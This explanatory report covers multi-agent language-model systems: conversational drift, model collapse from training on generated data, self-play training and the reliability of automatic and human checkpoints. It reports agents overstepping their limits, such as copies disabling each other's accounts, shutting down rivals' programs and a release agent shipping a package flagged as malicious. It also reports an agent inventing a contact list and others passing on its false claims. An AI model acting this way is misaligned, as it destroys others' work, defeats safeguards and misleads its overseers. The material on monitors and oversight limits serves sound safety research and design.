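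Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also behaved very differently when they had a goal. When copies of these models talked with nothing to do, most of their conversations dwindled to single emojis. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program on a shared server, but told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the other copies. The agents soon assumed that someone was sabotaging their work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

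Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, so the conflict was not due to chance. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. The two situations differ in more than the goal, since the agents on the server also had tools and could do damage. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that copies of an assistant will always drift into agreement, because copies with incompatible jobs can end up fighting.

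A compatible goal mainly helps a conversation end. Nearly all the sales conversations reached a deal, and few lasted long enough to turn into exchanges of thanks. But a goal did not keep customers in their roles, and conversations could still turn into pleasantries once the work was done.

An environment helps when it provides evidence that the agents are wrong. An action log can show that a check never took place, and a staff member may know the law on onions. This works only if the agents consult the evidence or someone shows it to them, and the Village agents rarely use their searchable history. A rich environment also doesn't prevent verbal habits, as the phrase "the ledger that remembers" shows.

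Controlled studies measure how often these failures occur, but only in short runs. The sales conversations averaged nine or ten turns, and Smallville lasted two game days. Field reports cover runs that last overnight or for months, when stranger things happen, but they favour whatever observers found striking, and people repeatedly intervene to fix problems. The evidence is therefore strongest for role loss, which Shekkizhar and colleagues measured in more than 2,500 conversations, and weakest for how often working agents pass on false claims.

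Emergence World falls between the two, running for weeks under fixed conditions but with one world per model. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* reports that in the first season, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a world of their own, while Claude agents in the mixed world committed some. Agents on GPT-5 Mini committed only two crimes but neglected their own survival, and all died within a week. The other models may have changed Claude's behaviour, or the difference may be due to chance. Running each world several times would help distinguish these explanations, but the second season alone used close to 50 billion tokens.

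## What happens when models are trained on their own exchanges

Deleting the agents' messages and memories would have removed the slogans from Emergence World. But if a developer had trained a model on those messages, the model could have repeated a slogan such as "the ledger remembers" in new conversations, with partners that had never seen it. Training could carry a factual error into new conversations in the same way.

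### Haggling over hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks at Facebook to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth different amounts to each agent, and neither could see the other's values. Each agent's score was the total value of the items it got, up to 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

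The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had them practise on each other and adjusted the weights according to the score. In simplified form, each word that an agent wrote received

credit = 0.95^(words until the end) × (score − average score)

Positive credit makes a word more likely next time. If an agent writes "hat hat me hat" and scores 8 when the average is 6, every word of that message gets positive credit, because the score is above average and the formula has no term for grammar. If the partner is also being trained, it can learn to respond to the garbled message, and then neither agent gains anything by returning to English.

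Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents led them away from human language. They therefore trained only one agent and kept its partner fixed. After every four updates based on the score, they made one update on the human negotiations.

According to the paper, which came out in June, the score did not reward the agents for hiding their meaning or for writing good English. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training and then tested the agents on people. News stories later that summer claimed instead that the agents had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm.

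Those tests showed a less obvious kind of drift. Practice raised the agent's average score against its fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. People walked away more often, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent. Agents trained or programmed to pursue a high score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people.

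### From French to German by way of English

Lu, Singhal and colleagues later studied this kind of language drift in a translation game. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), one agent translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the German. The researchers scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

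Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points, from 15.7, but lowered the English score by 10.2 points, from 29.4. The English contained repeated words and made-up words such as "acacgame", which the second agent had learned to translate. Keeping the first agent fixed preserved the English, but the German improved by only 5.3 points.

Seeded iterated learning avoids this trade-off by repeating four steps:

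1. Copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task with its partner for a short time.
3. Have the teacher translate many captions, and save its English.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate that English, and let the second agent adjust to the student.

The brief imitation is meant to pass on the teacher's regular habits but not its newest quirks, which are harder to learn. This method raised the German score by 12.6 points and held the English score steady. When the researchers stopped using it partway and went back to ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply. The method therefore has to run throughout training, because the reward still does not favor good English.

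Mixing in human text, as Lewis and colleagues did, also prevents drift, but giving that text more weight lowered the German score. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combines mixing with seeded iterated learning. Used alone, mixing could collapse late in training, and seeded iterated learning made agents worse at predicting human text.

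### Rare words disappear first

Models can also degrade without a partner or a task if each one learns to imitate text from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose rare content. Later, their output may lose most of its variety and bear little resemblance to the original data.

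Chance alone can cause this. Suppose that 1,000 recommendations by human gardeners mention the apple Ashmead's Kernel once. A model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new recommendations. The chance that none of them mentions Ashmead's Kernel is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model learns only from the new recommendations, it can't recover the missing apple. Given enough generations, every variety but one will disappear. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Real networks add further errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

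Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on the previous generation's continuations of those articles. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means a model predicts real text better. Training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation's output mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth generation's described something translated into more than 100 languages.

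The researchers generated this text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would have left out rare wording from the start. In another version, they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained that version for ten passes over the data instead of five, so keeping the original data may not account for all of the difference.

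### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data when they train a new model. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose when they replaced the previous stories with each new generation's, but it stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

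The accumulated collection was also larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with an equally large amount of purely synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly. A simplified case, in which each model fits a straight line to its data, shows why. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for generation i | Error added | Total after 100 generations |
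|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data | 1/i² | 1.6 |

When all earlier data are kept, the newest batch at generation i is only 1/i of the collection. Its random errors therefore shift the fit by about 1/i and add about 1/i² to the squared error. These additions sum to no more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

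The result is less clear for rare content. The original children's stories were simple and written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably contained few rare details to lose. In a test with pictures of faces, the models slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that error stays below a ceiling, because it can do so without ever approaching zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data can prevent the runaway decline that complete replacement with synthetic data causes. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good the first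 model is and how fast the training set grows.

*SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge when language models train on their own text, so fluent output is a poor sign that a model is still accurate.

### Labels by majority vote

Imitating one's own text can at best preserve what is already there. Self-play training aims higher, by having models set each other problems and rewarding good answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried this without any outside problems or answers. Two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes a maths problem and the Solver answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the Challenger receives

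reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match, which encourages problems that are hard for the Solver but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven answers matched, with a reward for producing the label, and the cycle starts again.

The base model Qwen3-4B averaged 42.6 on seven maths tests before training. The table shows four rounds of R-Zero and a version in which one model played both roles. Another model, Gemini, judged whether the labels were right.

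| Round | Score, two models | Labels right | Score, one model | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

When GPT-4o judged a different sample, it rated 79, 69 and 63 per cent of the labels correct in the first three rounds. The true level is therefore uncertain, but both judges found a steady fall. Accuracy fell partly because the Challenger produced harder problems, as intended. The Solver from the first round got 59 per cent of the first round's problems right and 47 per cent of the third's.

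A model can improve by training on the majority vote among its own answers. As with votes among agents, the majority is right more often than a single answer on questions the model mostly gets right, so training towards the majority tends to help on those questions. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a question, training tends to entrench it.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A smaller 0.6B model peaked in the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributed. After four rounds, the 4B model still scored about four points higher than it had before training, although they call the decline a collapse.

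### Answers from running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also had a model write its own problems, but they got the answers by running code. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds three, and chooses 4 as the input. Running the program in Python gives 11. The model may then have to predict the output, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from a few examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code also filters out programs that crash or give different results on a second run, so they aren't used in training.

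R-Zero rewards problems that divide the Solver's answers, so an ambiguous problem can receive as high a reward as a hard one. Absolute Zero instead measures the model's success rate against the true answer. A problem receives no reward if the model never solves it, and otherwise its reward is one minus the success rate.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on six maths tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Across maths and coding together, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion one gained 10.2 and a 14-billion one gained 13.2. On tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the larger two kept improving after 200 training steps.

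An outside check doesn't guarantee larger gains at first. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero, which has no outside check, with a method that has one. R-Zero had the higher average maths score on all four base models, for example 53.7 against 52.7 for Qwen3-8B. However, R-Zero had the advantage of practising on maths. The comparison also took place after 45 Solver training steps, when R-Zero's 4B model peaked, so it can't show which method would keep working for longer.

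### New wording, same problem

R-Zero works better with varied problems, and without the penalty for similar ones, the 4B model scored 45.8 instead of 49.1. But the penalty compares only the wording of problems within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a Challenger can therefore return to problems from earlier batches, or test the same skill in different words. "Three apple trees cost £60, so what does one cost?" and "A gardener shares 60 bulbs equally among three beds" have few words in common, but both require dividing 60 by 3.

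*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problems R-Zero generated stopped changing in useful ways early in training, around the time the Solver's progress levelled off. Standard word-based measures did not detect this, much as a growing vocabulary hid the narrowing of conversations between models with fixed weights.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study of self-improvement in which models got more answers right on the first try, but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The paper argues that once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training amounts to imitating itself. It also cites work that attributes stalls in long self-play runs to problem generators that learn to earn rewards without writing useful problems.

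### An outside signal or a second model

In R-Zero, using two models instead of one delayed the decline by two rounds but did not prevent it. Huang and colleagues think a model may be overconfident about problems it wrote itself. The second model had started as a copy of the first, and a partner with different training might help more. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) noted that few researchers had studied the long-term effects of this kind of training.

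Absolute Zero used one model for both roles, and its larger versions were still improving when the single-model version of R-Zero would have been long past its peak. The studies used different models and tasks, and their training steps are not directly comparable, but the source of the answers seems to matter more than the number of models.

Outside information can also come from documents or people. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions that a model writes, and they match or beat agents trained on prepared questions and answers. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, in which a model bases its questions on passages from a text collection. When Huang and colleagues added training on human-labelled problems after each round of R-Zero, the 4B model scored 51.3, compared with 49.0 after training on the labelled problems alone.

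An outside signal prevents drift only in what it measures. Fixed rules determined the value of the negotiating agents' deals, and the translating agents' German had to match human translations. Both groups got better at what was measured while their English got worse. Seeded iterated learning then slowed this drift without any new human text, so outside data isn't always necessary.

The quality of the check also matters. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites studies in which models trained on checked synthetic data did much better than those trained on unchecked data, and sometimes better than those trained on a full set of human-written data. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a check based on a narrow sample can speed up the loss of variety. For example, a checker based only on the apples sold in one shop would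 reject every mention of a variety the shop didn't sell.

Running code can confirm an answer without checking the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a 2026 study in which an isolated society of agents that kept learning from its own experience gradually lost its safety training.

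## Whether automatic checks can replace human checkpoints

Running a program can confirm an answer in a working pipeline, just as it can during training. But no program can fully test a market report or a contract, so a person or another model has to read it. If a person does this at every handover, the pipeline can go no faster than that person can read, and by the hundredth approval the person may have stopped reading closely. A language model can review everything quickly and cheaply, but it may have learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the work, in which case it will probably approve the mistake.

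### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known catalogue of what goes wrong in agent teams comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular systems. Experts studied 150 of the traces and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. To check that the definitions were clear, several people labelled the same traces independently, and the researchers measured their agreement as

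κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' agreement with each other, measured by κ, was 0.88. If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, a κ of 0.88 means that they agreed 94 per cent of the time. A language model then labelled the full collection, so the overall counts depend on an automatic check. The model's agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

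| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step, ignoring the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Leaving the task, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving wrong work |

These are shares of the failures recorded, not of the runs, since one run can contain several failures. The shares were similar in a smaller set of 210 traces, at 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent.

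The third category understates how much weak verification matters, because any fault in a finished product got past whatever checks there were, even if it began as a misunderstanding between agents. In one case, a team wrote a chess program and the team's reviewer confirmed that the code compiled, but nobody checked it against the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on programming tasks from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. A second redesign sent work back until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been addressed, or until it reached a round limit. Its success rate was 40.6 per cent. These rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the gains could be partly luck, and even the second redesign failed most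 of the tasks.

The catalogue covers failures between agents better than it covers ordinary software problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63 per cent of those failures were of types missing from the catalogue.

### Newer models still take each other's word

The models in those traces are now old, but verification remains a weak point. In runs with Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) identifies incorrect verification as the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. (The paper also gives a share for each kind of failure, but these add up to exactly the totals of Cemri and colleagues, so they are probably not a new count.)

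*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test by some of the researchers who found customer agents writing like sellers. It covered more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files that the others could not see.

The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against the source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about documents and websites. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading quotations that another agent had sent, without opening any of the four. When an agent wrongly said that it had no access to something, the others believed it and stopped trying.

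Some agents noticed a problem, but this did not change the outcome. In one software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and wrote "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. Checks happened reliably only where the system enforced them, for example with a program that compared two results and failed the round if they differed.

The researchers relied partly on automatic labelling and present their results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often. The agents were also free to decide whether to check, so the result doesn't show that they would check badly if told to. It does suggest that developers should build the check into the pipeline instead of hoping an agent will think of it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline with the same weakness, in which later stages gave a confident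 probability without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### What a checkpoint is worth

Suppose a pipeline has 20 stages, and each has a 2 per cent chance of adding a fault that no later agent repairs. The chance that the final product contains a fault is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Now add a checkpoint after every fifth stage. Five stages produce at least one fault 9.6 per cent of the time. If the checkpoint catches 80 per cent of the faulty batches and someone repairs them, the chance of a fault in the final product becomes

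1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.096)^4 ≈ 7.5%

This assumes that the reviewer never spoils a good batch. If it spoiled 2 per cent of them, the figure would nearly double, to 14 per cent. As with Reitich's revisions, a reviewer that rewrites what it reads can undo much of its own benefit.

One check at the end would do slightly better than four if it also caught 80 per cent of faulty products, leaving 6.6 per cent with a fault. But a late check probably wouldn't catch that many. In Singh and Pawar's pipelines, errors became harder to catch at each handover. Catching a fault early also avoids wasted work by later agents.

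Adding a second reviewer at each checkpoint could help a great deal or not at all. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faulty batches, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Reviewers at each checkpoint | Faulty batches missed | Final products with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% |
| One | 20% | 7.5% |
| Two, independent misses (ρ = 0) | 4% | 1.5% |
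| Two, partly shared misses (ρ = 0.5) | 12% | 4.5% |
| Two, fully shared misses (ρ = 1) | 20% | 7.5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the pair would still miss nearly 17 per cent of the faulty batches. Adding the second reviewer would double the cost and catch only about three more of every hundred faulty batches.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

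Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on a larger share of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for using one leading developer's model to check another's.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both are wrong, and they are not the correlation in the formula above. They do help show how a reviewer can approve a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it is also wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases, it accepts 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the first model's wrong answers.

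When the researchers used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A cheap model is therefore a doubtful judge of a more accurate, expensive one, unless it can check answers against something other than its own.

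Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested document review more directly than multiple-choice questions can. The study planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Their misses only partly overlapped, so using extra reviewers was worthwhile.

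All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer can't tell that a detail is missing unless it knows what should be there. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the combined reports might have contained many. Someone would have to separate them from the real errors, and a pipeline that acted on every report could spoil good work.

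### Which check catches what

Having two language models read the same text is only one kind of check. Others bring in outside evidence or limit how long a fault can continue.

| Check | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Work that fails a stated requirement | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Returning to the original source | False claims and altered details | Errors in the source |
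| A different model | Slips peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to both |
| A fresh context | Errors that follow from earlier messages | Errors the model makes anyway |
| A limit on turns | Loops and endless thanks | Mistakes made before the limit |
| An alarm based on embeddings | Changes of subject, near-repeats | False claims on the right subject |
| A person | Implausible results, misunderstood aims | Small faults in convincing work |

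Tests are easy to repeat and do not depend on another model's judgement, but they cover only what their designers thought to check. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, agents for a client and a vendor settled a dispute over poor service and filed matching agreements for $24,000. The agreements passed all ten checks on the outcome, but a separate review gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problems.

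Checking against the source has some of the clearest support. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts of company figures, some of which contained one wrong number, such as a figure from another year or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up lines in the company's financial statement. With one lookup it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. It missed errors only when it hadn't looked up the right line. The comparisons were easy, with a definite right answer for each figure, but for a task like this, more lookups seem a better use of money than a second reviewer that makes only one.

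A reviewer who has the source can also find omissions by comparing the two texts. Between agents, a form with required fields can similarly show what is missing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without saying where the traveller will start. If the request arrives as ordinary text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office and books from the wrong airport, but if it arrives as a form with the departure field empty, the agent stops and asks. This works only for details that the form's designer expected to need.

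Giving a reviewer a fresh context is the easiest way to make it more independent. GPT-4 rejected most of its own snowballed claims when shown them in a new session, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests, a failed attempt in the prompt worsened results even when it was labelled as wrong. A reviewer should therefore probably see the finished work and the source, but not the reasoning behind the work.

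Changing the model as well should help with mistakes that only one model makes, but it is no guarantee. In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude agent that went looking for it created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents, built on models from more than one company, searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them that it didn't exist. Any of them could have opened the file or checked who had made it.

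### Turn limits and drift alarms

Limits on turns can end conversations that repeat themselves or run on too long. Cemri and colleagues attributed 15.7 per cent of the failures they counted to repeated steps and 12.4 per cent to agents failing to recognise when to stop. A limit would cut many of these short, but the task would still be unfinished. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some teams kept asking each other for information and never submitted anything, while some lead agents submitted their work before the others had replied. When a pipeline reaches its limit, it should treat the work as incomplete and pass it to a person or another procedure, because the latest draft may be no better than the first.

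A drift alarm compares the embedding of each message with that of the task or of recent messages, and warns when the distance is too large or too small. It could have caught the conversations that moved from apple trees to patience. It would be unlikely to catch the false claim that the Bramley needs no pollination partner, because true and false sentences about pollination have nearly the same embedding.

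Evidence that such alarms prevent failures is thin. Ganguly and colleagues estimate the risk of a wrong answer partly from embeddings of the agents' messages. The chance that their method gave a wrong answer a higher risk estimate than a right one ranged from about 0.49 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, with the worst results on medical questions and the smallest model. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system that monitors agent teams as they run, mainly targets agents that ignore their instructions or each other, and leaves most verification failures to future work. For now, an alarm seems useful for deciding where to look, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the work is right.

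### How well people review

Human checkpoints can also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or subtly wrong. They often missed the subtle faults but felt highly confident. They either ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

Better displays may not make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People who saw the usual record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could do harm in a pipeline, where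 an approval ends the search for mistakes.

Experts reading scientific papers do not do much better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers planted major errors in papers and sent them to peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and 68 per cent didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. A reviewer who caught a third of the faulty batches in the 20-stage pipeline would reduce the share of faulty products from 33 to 23 per cent.

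Litvak's best system caught 71 per cent of its planted errors, but the papers and errors differed from those given to human reviewers, so this doesn't prove that models are better reviewers than people. Still, the result makes it hard to treat human approval as the standard that automatic checks must match. An automatic check that misses two errors in three is inadequate even if human reviewers do no better.

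People and agents also find different things. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably found technical problems and faults in the code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found a similar division in three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. The agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs, while the person could see when a result made no physical sense. In the three experiments, the person caught only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents, the cogs, and rarely made the repairs. But an agent that reads only logs might never have noticed some of the errors the person caught.

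Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents in ordinary work. Reviewers there may pay less attention because they have other things to do, or more because mistakes have real consequences.

### Official guidance

The report by Reid and colleagues, prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government in August 2026, is among the most detailed official guidance on these questions. It offers a choice of controls for each risk and lets organisations decide which are worthwhile. At the time, few of the companies the researchers consulted were deliberately connecting agents to each other, so some of the advice is for systems that were not yet common.

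For automatic checks, the report suggests comparing the final product with the user's original request, since the task can remain undone even when every agent does its part correctly. It also suggests periodically rechecking important facts against outside sources, and marking which shared files someone has verified, which might have saved the Village agents four days.

Human review is limited by how much people can read. If agents request 600 approvals a day and each careful review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If a program handles the low-risk, reversible requests and sends the remaining 5 per cent to a person, review takes two and a half hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when requests exceed it. Irreversible, unusual or high-impact actions should still go to a person.

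*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further, calling for people to supervise agents while they work, because neither testing beforehand nor reviewing the output reliably catches their errors. This is reasonable for agents that can send money or delete files, but supervising every agent this way would bring back the overload that the Australian guidance is meant to avoid.

Reviewers also need the power to stop the work. In the Village, people repeatedly pointed out that the contact list was false, but each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

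Reid and colleagues advise organisations to test their human reviewers by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch. The same test would suit automatic reviewers, and it needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Over that range, the share of the 20-stage pipeline's final products that contain a fault falls from 15 to 3 per cent.
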